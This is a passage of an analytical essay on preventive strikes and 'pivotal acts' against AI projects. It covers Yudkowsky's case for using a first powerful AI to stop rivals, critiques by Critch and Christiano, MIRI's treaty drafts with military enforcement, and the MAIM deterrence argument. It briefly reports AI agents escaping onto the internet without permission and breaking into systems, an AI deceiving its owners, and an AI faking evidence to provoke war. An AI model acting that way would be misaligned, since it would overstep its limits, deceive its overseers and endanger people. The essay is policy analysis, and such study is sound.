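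If nothing else has changed by the time the delay ends, the attacker has to strike again or accept that the other country will get the bomb. Robert Johnson estimated that each attack on China would gain four or five years. At that rate, the United States would have needed about six attacks to keep China from getting a bomb between 1964 and the end of the Cold War, and each would probably have been harder than the last. Iraq's nuclear sites were attacked in 1980, 1981, 1991, 1993 and 1998, and Iran's in 2025 and 2026. The delay from sabotage is also temporary. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran replaced them. Stuxnet was an early example of the methods that some strategists now propose using against AI projects.

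Supporters of such raids can fairly answer that repetition is tolerable if each attack does little harm. The Osirak raid killed eleven people, and a government that believed Begin's forecast would gladly have repeated it every few years. In the formula, a very small c can justify a strike even when s is low. But a smaller raid does not necessarily carry a smaller risk of a wider war. Fuhrmann thinks that war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, and perhaps likely, if Indira Gandhi had carried out the attack on Kahuta that she had approved.

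An attack can also deprive the attacker of its best source of information, as it did in Iraq. United Nations weapons inspectors left the country just before American and British aircraft bombed it in December 1998, and did not return for almost four years. During that time the United States came to believe that Saddam was rebuilding his nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators concluded that he had ended it in 1991.

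## Pivotal acts: using a first powerful AI to stop all others

Governments ordered the raids on Osirak, al Kibar and Natanz. Some writers on AI have argued that decisive action against dangerous AI may have to come instead from whoever first builds a powerful AI that does what it is told, which may well be a company. They call such an action a pivotal act, a term that comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

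### What the term means

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the term to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". According to the entry, the odd time scale keeps people from stretching the term to cover whatever they already wanted to study. Someone writing about unemployed truck drivers, for example, could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI.

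The entry compares AI research to dealing from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are fatal ones. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be welcome but not pivotal. The entry also lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as not pivotal, because neither would solve the alignment problem.

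A pivotal act in this sense does not have to involve force. In one of the entry's examples, an AI copies the minds of fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so each can do more than a year of alignment work in an hour. The entry treats a world government that monitors dangerous technologies, much like the one Russell wanted, as a borderline case.

In most arguments, "pivotal act" now means a single action, usually done with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* describes first hearing the term discussed in 2020 and seeing it spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. It suggests that most people picked up the term from context rather than from its definition.

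### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky gave the best-known case for such an act in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Its argument about pivotal acts is roughly as follows.

1. The first time anyone runs a dangerously capable AI that is not aligned, it kills everyone, so nobody can learn from the mistake and try again.
2. The necessary chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. Two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too.
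3. If the leading developers all hold back, they only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole world.
4. A careful group that builds only a weak, safe AI does not change what the others do.
5. While only one or a few groups have AGI, one of them must therefore use it to do something that stops the rest.
6. An AI able to do that is also able to kill everyone, so its builders must have designed it successfully not to.

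His usual example of the fifth step is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. He wrote that he did not advocate this. He offered it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would need, because he thought every known pivotal act was too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss in public. Later that month he gave a different reason, saying he had chosen the phrase to be frank about how frightening such acts are. The phrase conveys the scale, but readers who do not know what the real act would be cannot estimate how many people it would harm or judge whether its benefits would justify that harm.

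In the sixth step, Yudkowsky argued that no modest AI could end the danger by doing something clever and harmless. He reasoned that developers who do not want to stop are about as capable as the people who want to stop them, so anyone who cannot stop them today will need an AI that can do things its owners could not have worked out themselves. He thought any AI that was safe merely because it was weak would be too weak to do this. A sponge is safe, he wrote, but building one does not prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

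This argument is strongest against plans that rely on persuasion alone, such as using a chatbot to improve public debate, and weaker against plans in which a government stops AI companies, because a government has authority over them. Yudkowsky has to rule out that case in his third step, and he does so by treating a worldwide halt as unachievable.

### When an act of this kind would be necessary

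Under the usual definitions, a pivotal act would be preventive rather than preemptive, because it would come before anyone had built the AI it was meant to stop. Its advocates think waiting for an attack would be fatal. Whether they are right depends on how a conflict between powerful AI systems would go.

- The attacker has the advantage. Either attack is easier than defence in at least one kind of conflict, or a small lead in intelligence outweighs a large lead in computers, factories and weapons.
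- The attack is cheap or easy to hide, so that governments cannot enforce a ban on preparing it.

Nuclear weapons meet the first condition but not the second. No country has a good defence against them, but they require scarce uranium and industrial plants that are hard to hide, and only nine states have them. If a decisive AI attack needed similar plants, governments could watch for them instead of having to stop every AI project in the world.

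The argument for a pivotal act fails at the fifth step if defence is easy or if resources matter more than intelligence. A dangerous new AI would start with few resources, in a world where states and companies already had many fairly well-aligned systems working on defence. Those systems could contain it, provided it was not far more capable than they were and they did not collude with it. The second condition matters because a group of AI systems that cooperate with each other rather than with people offers no more protection than a single system.

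Advocates reply that an attacker can choose how to attack and needs only one method that works, so defenders have to be secure against every kind of attack, including those nobody has thought of. New technology also keeps changing the balance, so a defence that holds against one generation of AI may fail against the next. But a choice of attacks does not guarantee victory. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine in 2022 and still failed to win quickly. An advocate can answer that Russia could have annihilated Ukraine with its nuclear weapons but wanted to conquer it instead.

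Deterrence might also make a pivotal act unnecessary. One reader of an essay by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the leading project could leave other AIs alone but threaten to shut down any that actively tried to harm many people. This would break far fewer norms than shutting down all other AIs in advance. It would work only if the project could recognise such an attempt in time, and the reader conceded that a careful project might not keep its lead.

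### How reliable the AI would have to be

The closing-window formula needs a change here, because a pivotal act that goes wrong may itself be the catastrophe. Let q be the chance that waiting ends in everyone's death, and a the chance that the group's own AI is aligned. Suppose that an aligned AI carries out the act and harms nobody, while an unaligned one kills everyone. Waiting then carries a risk of q and acting a risk of 1 − a, so acting is safer only when

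a > 1 − q.

Someone who puts q at 0.95 should act with an AI that has just over a 5 per cent chance of being aligned, while someone who puts q at 0.2 should want a chance above 80 per cent. If even a successful act would kill one person in eight, about a billion people, these thresholds rise to roughly 6 and 91 per cent. Yudkowsky's standard in *AGI Ruin* is similar in spirit to the lower thresholds, since he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task if its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50 per cent.

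The two probabilities are also linked. If alignment is very hard, q is high, but the group's own AI is probably unaligned too. If alignment is easy, the group can trust its AI, but its rivals can trust theirs, so q is lower. The argument therefore works best if one group can align its AI and the others can't or don't bother to. That is possible, since safety work takes time and a careless developer can skip it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, replying to Critch in 2022, expected this and thought it would make careful projects much slower than careless ones. If so, the first group with AGI is less likely to be a careful one.

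Events in 2026 do not suggest that developers are close to having an AI they could trust with such a task. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission that spring and were breaking into other companies' systems by July.

### Critch's objections

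Critch had criticised the idea two months before Yudkowsky published his list. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first laboratory with AGI should shut down all the others by force, and others who joked about it ambiguously.

He agreed with them that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after someone builds a safe AGI, one of those projects will probably cause it. But he denied that the first developer has to deal with this alone. Well before it has AGI, a company will probably develop abilities that outsiders had thought impossible or harmless. It can demonstrate them to influential people with no stake in the matter, who can help bring in regulation.

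Critch's other objections concern the years before the act, and they would apply even if the act itself went perfectly.

- A company with such a plan needs staff who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with it.
- As the company grows, its staff will start to suspect each other of not supporting the plan.
- People who leave will take news of the plan to competitors, who will fear for their property and perhaps their lives. They will race harder and take more risks to get AGI first.
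- If the company wins, its staff will feel pressure to use the AI quickly, before anyone can stop them.

On this account, the plan can raise q even if no one carries it out. Eisenhower's Planning Board had a similar worry in 1954, when it considered whether Soviet leaders might strike first if they thought an American attack was certain.

Critch thought humanity should develop the means to shut down dangerous computers in an emergency, but that AGI companies should not be the ones to do it. Using an AGI for this would add another danger, since the AGI might be deceiving its owners.

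Several readers answered that Critch was too hopeful about governments. One asked what good it does to call something the United Nations' job if nobody can get it to care. This reader thought advocates of pivotal acts had committed no fallacy and were just more pessimistic than Critch about persuading anyone. That is probably the main disagreement, and by late 2026 the evidence on it was mixed. MIRI reports that heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees have called for a potential slowdown of the industry. Although these calls don't stop anyone from training a model, they show more support than most people expected in 2022.

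### A process instead of an act

In June 2022 Critch proposed an alternative to pivotal acts. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes the result that humanity needs from the way it comes about. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but what Critch called a pivotal process if many states and companies each built and approved a part. He thought a process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and easier because it would not alarm everyone else, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

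Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would run the "global dictatorship" needed to monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. Another reader asked what would happen if the devices were in the United States and the suspect computers were in China or Russia. These are fair questions, because a process that ends in worldwide monitoring needs some way to deal with those who refuse, and Critch's example doesn't include one. But Yudkowsky's reply overlooks that states that negotiate an inspection system can limit it, share control of it and withdraw from it, which they could not do if a company had already imposed the system on them.

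In the discussion under Critch's essay, Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes, but his main objection was to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. If an act turns out to be necessary, he argued, people who have spent years thinking openly about it will do it better than people who improvise at the last minute. He also pointed out that a cautious rule can reduce the harm a project causes while increasing the harm that follows. For example, American regulators had restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from faulty tests but caused much greater harm from having too few.

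The researcher Jan Kulveit disagreed with Bensinger. He thought the term "pivotal act" led people to consider only sudden, dramatic changes and ignore the combined effect of many small ones, such as getting a fifth more developers each year to take safety seriously. He estimated a chance of about 2 to 5 per cent that a planned pivotal act would be the solution. He also suggested that people almost certain of disaster will favour drastic gambles that slightly more hopeful people would refuse. Bensinger rejected this description and compared a pivotal act to the one key that fits a particular lock.

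Openness would not remove Critch's worry about fear and racing. A company that discusses such plans in public will frighten its rivals immediately, and keeping the discussion private only delays this until someone leaks the plans. Bensinger's argument fits scholars better than companies, because a scholar who studies pivotal acts has no AI to carry one out with.

### Christiano's disagreement

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky's list within weeks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agreed that powerful AI could permanently disempower humanity and that getting everyone to refrain from building it would be a very difficult political problem. But he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, without any single step having to be decisive. They could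 speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and take up the resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow.

Christiano also questioned whether Yudkowsky's choice made sense on Yudkowsky's own estimates. A strong government policy on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano thought it was still much more likely than human survival was by Yudkowsky's overall estimate. Someone that pessimistic about alignment has little reason to prefer a plan that depends on it. Christiano thought only extreme confidence about the details of politics could justify the preference, and that Yudkowsky did not know enough about government to be that confident.

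Christiano's third objection was that an AI company able to take away the world's advanced computers would have a decisive strategic advantage and could use the same force to impose any other policy. States would be right to see the company as a threat to their existence. He expected them to respond much more strongly than Yudkowsky assumed, and he doubted that a company could secretly prepare to do this.

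A pivotal act by a company differs most from an attack by a state in who has authority over it. The company's directors would be deciding for eight billion people who had not authorized them to, and relying on their own engineers' opinion that the AI was safe. Truman could dismiss an officer who talked of starting a war. Once a company's AI had overwhelming power, no official could overrule the company, and if the AI turned out to be unaligned, the company could not overrule the AI either. An advocate can reply that authority matters little if everyone is dead, but that reply depends on the company having judged both q and its own AI correctly, and people who disagreed could not make it check.

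By the spring of 2026, four years of progress had made some of the disagreement easier to judge. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), by the user "lc" of the discussion site LessWrong, compared both men's claims with that progress and found that Christiano's had held up better. Developers had trained their models on many short tasks and used them alongside people, much as Christiano had expected, and the models were already useful for some safety research. The review argues that the idea of a pivotal act had misled readers into thinking an AI must be overwhelmingly powerful before it can help. It also argues that governments could easily prevent dangerous AI for more than two years if they were serious, because the most advanced models now need enormous resources.

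Defenders of Yudkowsky replied in the comments that gradual progress so far is weak evidence of what will happen near the danger point, since a model may seem harmless in one version and successfully hide its behaviour in the next. One commenter added that Christiano now thought a slow transition only 40 per cent likely. Christiano defined a slow transition as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The record since 2022 therefore supports Christiano's view of how AI would develop up to 2026, but it cannot yet show whether small measures are enough against much more powerful systems.

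### From pivotal acts to an international ban

MIRI itself has largely moved away from this approach. MIRI (2025) describes its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe, and its later work as raising the alarm. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the organisation changed course because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

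The first reason also undermines the case for a pivotal act, which needs an aligned AI to carry it out. As Yudkowsky's colleagues lost hope in alignment, they raised their estimate of q and lowered their estimate of a, until the lower a made the plan useless to them. The second reason revives the exception in his third step. In 2022 he mentioned a worldwide halt to hardware and software progress as the one thing that could lift the time limit, but he did not think it likely. He now asks for such a halt. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he told the *New York Times* that he would call his 2025 book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down.

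MIRI's researchers have also rejected a version of the plan in which a government replaces the company. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four possible futures, including one in which the United States races to build advanced AI and uses it to take control of AI development everywhere. A government would have more authority than a company to do this, at least over its own citizens. The researchers still consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable, and they accept only the future in which countries build the means to halt dangerous AI and agree to use them.

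In November 2025 MIRI published a draft of such an agreement, and an updated version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), appeared in July 2026. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that better AI or new training methods could weaken it. They also acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, as Critch's readers had told him in 2022. This kind of agreement needs no aligned AI and gives no company power over the rest of the world, but its members would have to decide what to do about a country that refused to join.

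## The 2023 call for an AI moratorium enforced by airstrikes

In March 2023 Yudkowsky had already said what he thought countries should do about one that refused to join a ban on dangerous AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had just published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that this was far too little, since making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years. He called instead for an AI moratorium, a binding halt to training above a set level of computing power. It would have these terms:

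- a worldwide halt to new large training runs, with no end date and no exception for governments or armies
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs
- a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, which would fall over the years as training methods improved
- tracking of every GPU sold
- immediate agreements between countries to stop the banned work from moving abroad

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should "be less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a violation of the moratorium, and be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear war, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less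 likely.

Such an airstrike would be preventive because it would come before anyone had trained a dangerous AI in the datacenter. The policy is also a conditional threat, since a country could avoid the strike by not building the cluster.

### Conventional weapons and plain warnings

Some readers took the article as a call for nuclear strikes, or for private citizens to bomb datacenters. Yudkowsky rejected both readings on Twitter and again in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He meant that governments allied under a treaty should use conventional weapons against datacenters if diplomacy failed. The nuclear risk he had in mind was that the country attacked might retaliate. He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first and sees no reason to break it, because a conventional missile can destroy a datacenter.

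The article supports him on this, but his critics could point to something he had said before writing it. He had imagined a future in which the United States and China signed a treaty to use nuclear weapons to enforce the ban. He later withdrew the example and apologised for it.

In 2026 he gave the example of North Korea, which he believes has about fifty nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, he would want the United States and China to demand that it shut the datacenter down, and to destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons if it refused. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk.

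Yudkowsky wants governments to make this threat plainly and long in advance, because he thinks a vague one is more likely to end in war. Russia might believe that threatening nuclear retaliation would stop the allies from bombing a large Russian cluster, when in fact they would bomb it anyway. Russia would then build the cluster, the allies would bomb it, and the two sides would be in a war that Russia might have avoided if it had understood the allies' intentions. This could happen even if the allies were wrong about AI, since they would act on what they believed. He blames similar misunderstandings for Hitler's invasion of Poland in 1939 and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

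The Polish case supports his argument less than he suggests. He says Hitler mistook the polite language of British diplomats for weakness. But Hitler also relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who believed the British were bluffing and had persuaded Hitler of it. Plainer language does little to correct that belief. The allies enforcing a moratorium would have to persuade a nuclear power that they would risk their own cities over a data center. Lackey saw the same difficulty in Russell's ultimatum to Stalin.

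Yudkowsky also has a moral reason for speaking plainly. An effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war, and he thinks anyone who proposes such a treaty should admit this so that others can judge whether it justifies the harm.

### The risk of nuclear escalation

One critic imagined China making the threat instead. In this scenario, Xi Jinping becomes convinced that AI might kill everyone and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb the datacenters of Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at below 1 per cent, because American officials would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums if they gave in. They would probably speed up their research and hide their datacenters. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and AI would be no safer.

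Under Yudkowsky's plan, the countries making the threat would have shut down their own large clusters first, an important point that the comparison leaves out. He wrote in 2023 that China needed to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. A government can more easily accept a demand that the countries making it have already met. Some of his defenders also expect that smaller countries would give way to diplomacy or sanctions once the major powers had signed. A nuclear power that thought the others were wrong about AI would be much less likely to give way.

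The same critic argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options, such as spending enormous sums on alignment research and cutting off a defiant country's supply of chips. Such policies would make q in the closing-window formula much lower than it is now.

Suppose an airstrike kills few people directly but has a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion. The expected death toll is 200 million. If the datacenter would otherwise cause the death of all 8 billion people with probability q, and the strike has an even chance of preventing this, it saves 4 billion × q lives on average. The strike then saves more lives than it takes only if q is above 5 per cent.

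Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, according to Scher and colleagues. That estimate covers all future AI development, whereas q is the danger from a single datacenter. A q of 10 per cent might favour striking, but if q is 1 per cent, a strike would kill 200 million people on average to save 40 million. An advocate can answer that if one datacenter went unpunished, other countries would restart their programmes, so the true q is close to the danger from AI as a whole. Much of the case for risking nuclear war therefore depends on whether a moratorium could survive one violation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's withdrawal and its first bomb, but if a violation of the moratorium produced a superintelligence, there might be nobody left to repair the agreement.

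Airstrikes could also hit the wrong target. The critic suggested that an AI that wanted to destroy humanity could fake evidence of a hidden cluster in a nuclear-armed country and wait for the governments to fight. Governments can misread evidence without an AI deceiving them, as American officials did with the plant at Baotou in 1964 and Iraq's weapons programme before 2003.

### From an article to a draft treaty

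In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. The book's website includes MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an example of the treaty they want. The agreement Scher and colleagues published that November is a revised version of this draft.

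Both drafts measure training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs, and computing power in H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. The November version has these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10²² operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
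| Keeping chips worth more than 16 H100s in one cluster | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A hidden cluster of that size would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Both limits are strict. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4.

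In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted a cap on computation that would fall as methods improved. Scher and colleagues also want to slow the improvement itself. Each year, developers need only about a third of the computation they needed the year before to reach a given level of ability, so a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² within three years to keep out equally capable models. If methods kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous too. So that no one has to monitor those, the draft bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

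Article XII covers the use of force, termed "Protective Actions". A member country may act if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, it must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. The response must be proportionate, and the attacker must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow the government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

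A country that withdraws from the agreement must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, members may still attack it.

Scher and colleagues explain that they spelled all this out, where similar treaties leave it implicit, because a threat deters better when everyone understands it. Doing so also let them add limits, but these are weaker than they look, because each member decides for itself whether to strike and an Executive Council reviews the decision only afterwards. In the version on the book's website, the council has fifteen members and decides most matters by majority vote. In the November version, it consists at first of only the United States and China, which must agree unanimously, so either could block a finding that its own airstrike was unjustified.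 Abecassis, who co-wrote the November draft, describes the arrangement as a "defensive military coalition", but a small country outside it might think that two great powers had given themselves permission to bomb it.

A strike may also require fairly little evidence. Under the version on the website, members must assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A well-funded university laboratory owns about sixteen H100s, and a cluster only slightly larger would pose a far smaller danger than the 5 per cent in the example above. The requirement of proportionality ought to protect such a laboratory from an airstrike, but the country considering the strike would judge whether it was proportionate.

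A critic of the TIME article had asked what would happen if Uganda built an AI to find a cure for a local disease without having signed any agreement. Under the drafts, a member could do such medical work with supervision, but under the website's terms, a country outside the treaty could not own a large cluster at all.

### Attacking a country that did not sign

Treaties normally bind only the countries that join them. Yudkowsky accepts this and calls an alliance that threatens a non-member "extraordinary". Article XII is meant to address the problem by invoking the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. According to the article, self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions" because AI threats are so large and fast.

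Bombing a datacenter to enforce a moratorium goes further than the doctrine of preventive self-defence, which most lawyers already reject, because the country building it may not intend to attack anyone and may believe that its AI will be safe. Members of a moratorium treaty can promise not to object to strikes on each other, but they cannot waive the rights of a country that has not joined. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over any conflicting treaty.

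The Security Council could make a strike lawful by authorising it. It might authorise one against North Korea if no permanent member objected, but Russia would veto one against itself. Yudkowsky used Russia in 2023 as his example of a nuclear power that might refuse to join.

He also cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent, though the Security Council condemned the raid and it seems to have led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Osirak shows that one state can bomb another's facility without starting a wider war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is a poor guide to what would follow an attack on Russia or North Korea.

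The drafts list other precedents, including the Stuxnet worm, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran in June 2025. These show that governments sometimes take such action, but they also reveal a practical problem with Article XII. Under the article, an attacker is supposed to stop once the coalition has verified that the danger is gone, but Iraq and Iran shut inspectors out after they were attacked. If a country did the same after an attack on its datacenters, the coalition might never be able to verify that the danger was gone.

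### The charge of encouraging private violence

Some critics think that predicting extinction and talking about airstrikes to prevent it will inspire people to commit violence on their own. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas. Authorities said he had written about AI's risk to humanity and travelled to the city to kill Altman, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported.

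Five days after the attack, a man slipped into the lobby of Anthropic, another AI company, and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes this and several other threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people who threaten or attack supporters of AI aren't worried about extinction. Fortune (2026) reports that someone fired thirteen shots that April at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a local datacenter, and left a note that read "no data centers".

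In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan called the attack on Altman's home "the predictable endpoint of an ideology". He described the suspect as a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. PauseAI denies that the suspect was a member. According to its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on the day it happened. PauseAI condemned it too, as did Stop AI, a separate protest group that Goldman (2026) also profiled in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

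An article in Dossier made a more philosophical version of the charge. It accepted that the movement's leaders had condemned the violence, but argued that anyone who judges actions only by their consequences and thinks extinction is likely must at some point find violence justified if petitions fail. It criticized the movement's prominent figures because none had explained why that point would never come.

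In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after the attack, Yudkowsky answers that private violence cannot stop superintelligence, however desperate the attacker. If the head of one laboratory tried to shut it down, its owners would replace him, and if a government ruined one company, others would buy the chips. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Only a rule that applies everywhere could work, and only governments can enforce one. Private attacks also reduce public sympathy for the movement, which it needs to get such a rule.

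In the formula, Yudkowsky is saying that s is close to zero for a private attack. This answers people who share his picture of the industry, but it does not rule out violence that might succeed. When people asked whether he would approve of terrorism if it worked, he said he would not and pointed to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", where he argues that people deceive themselves too easily to trust their own reasoning when they conclude that they should do harm for a greater good. This is a better reply to Dossier, because it holds even when the sums seem to favour violence.

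He also claims that nonviolent movements succeed more often, but the evidence is thinner than he implies, at least on public sympathy. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Reports of nonviolent protest made readers more favourable to the cause, while reports of violent protest had no clear effect. This is a reason to prefer peaceful protest, but it doesn't show that violence always backfires.

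Yudkowsky distinguishes his proposal from private violence by saying that lawful force is predictable and avoidable, and comes from a short list of known sources. An airstrike after a clear warning could meet that description, unlike a firebomb thrown at a house at night. But a strike on a country that had never accepted the treaty, without the Security Council's approval, would probably be illegal even if it were predictable.

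None of this makes Yudkowsky responsible for the attack on Altman's home. Authorities linked the attack to the suspect's fear of AI, which many people share without wanting anyone to use force. Yudkowsky argues that if AI might kill everyone, people must be free to say so, even though a disturbed listener may do something terrible. Critics can reasonably ask leaders to condemn such attacks, and the leaders have done so.

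### Datacenters in wartime and the position of governments

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third datacenter, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Two of the three groups of datacenters in Amazon's Emirates region went offline. The Uptime Institute, which advises the datacenter industry, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

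Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and that Amazon told customers to expect a long recovery. The attacks also interrupted banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026), who pointed out that a datacenter has a fixed location that a drone can reach.

Even a country under heavy bombardment can therefore damage datacenters easily. A few drones were enough, and one caused damage without hitting the building. But these were ordinary commercial sites in known places. A government that expected an attack could put its chips underground or spread them out, as Iran did with its nuclear plants. The disruption to banks also shows that Article XII's rule about protecting essential services may be hard to follow if the same buildings train AI models and process payments. The attacks provide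 little evidence about escalation because the countries were already at war.

Iran was retaliating for the bombing of its territory, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. No government is known to have endorsed force for that purpose. Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence even to agree to a halt. MIRI replies that political will often seems impossible until a crisis suddenly creates it. It expects the two countries to start with smaller steps, such as tracking chips and warning each other about large training runs.

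Some politicians have shown interest in the peaceful parts of the plan. According to MIRI, members of both houses of Congress have asked for specific proposals. Yudkowsky says the sponsors of a proposed American ban on new datacenters asked for his opinion, and he told them that an AI in another country could kill people just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. The export ban would make it harder for a country outside an agreement to build a large cluster, but it would not authorise airstrikes.

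## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the risk of preventive attack

A moratorium treaty depends on governments agreeing that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that rival states would have reason to stop each other even without such an agreement. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

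*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, restates the reasoning roughly as follows.

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent and field new weapons fast enough to dominate every rival, and might even escape nuclear retaliation.
2. No rival can rely on its promise to use this power peacefully, which is the commitment problem again.
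3. If the state loses control of the AI, its rivals are in danger too.
4. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
5. They can do so, because the largest datacenters are hard to hide or bury, security at most AI companies is poor, and the best chips come through fragile supply chains.
6. A government that knows all this will hesitate to make the attempt.

A worried state would start with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on datacenters. Above all, Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. They consider this the most plausible way for one state to leap far ahead, and a plausible way to lose control of AI.

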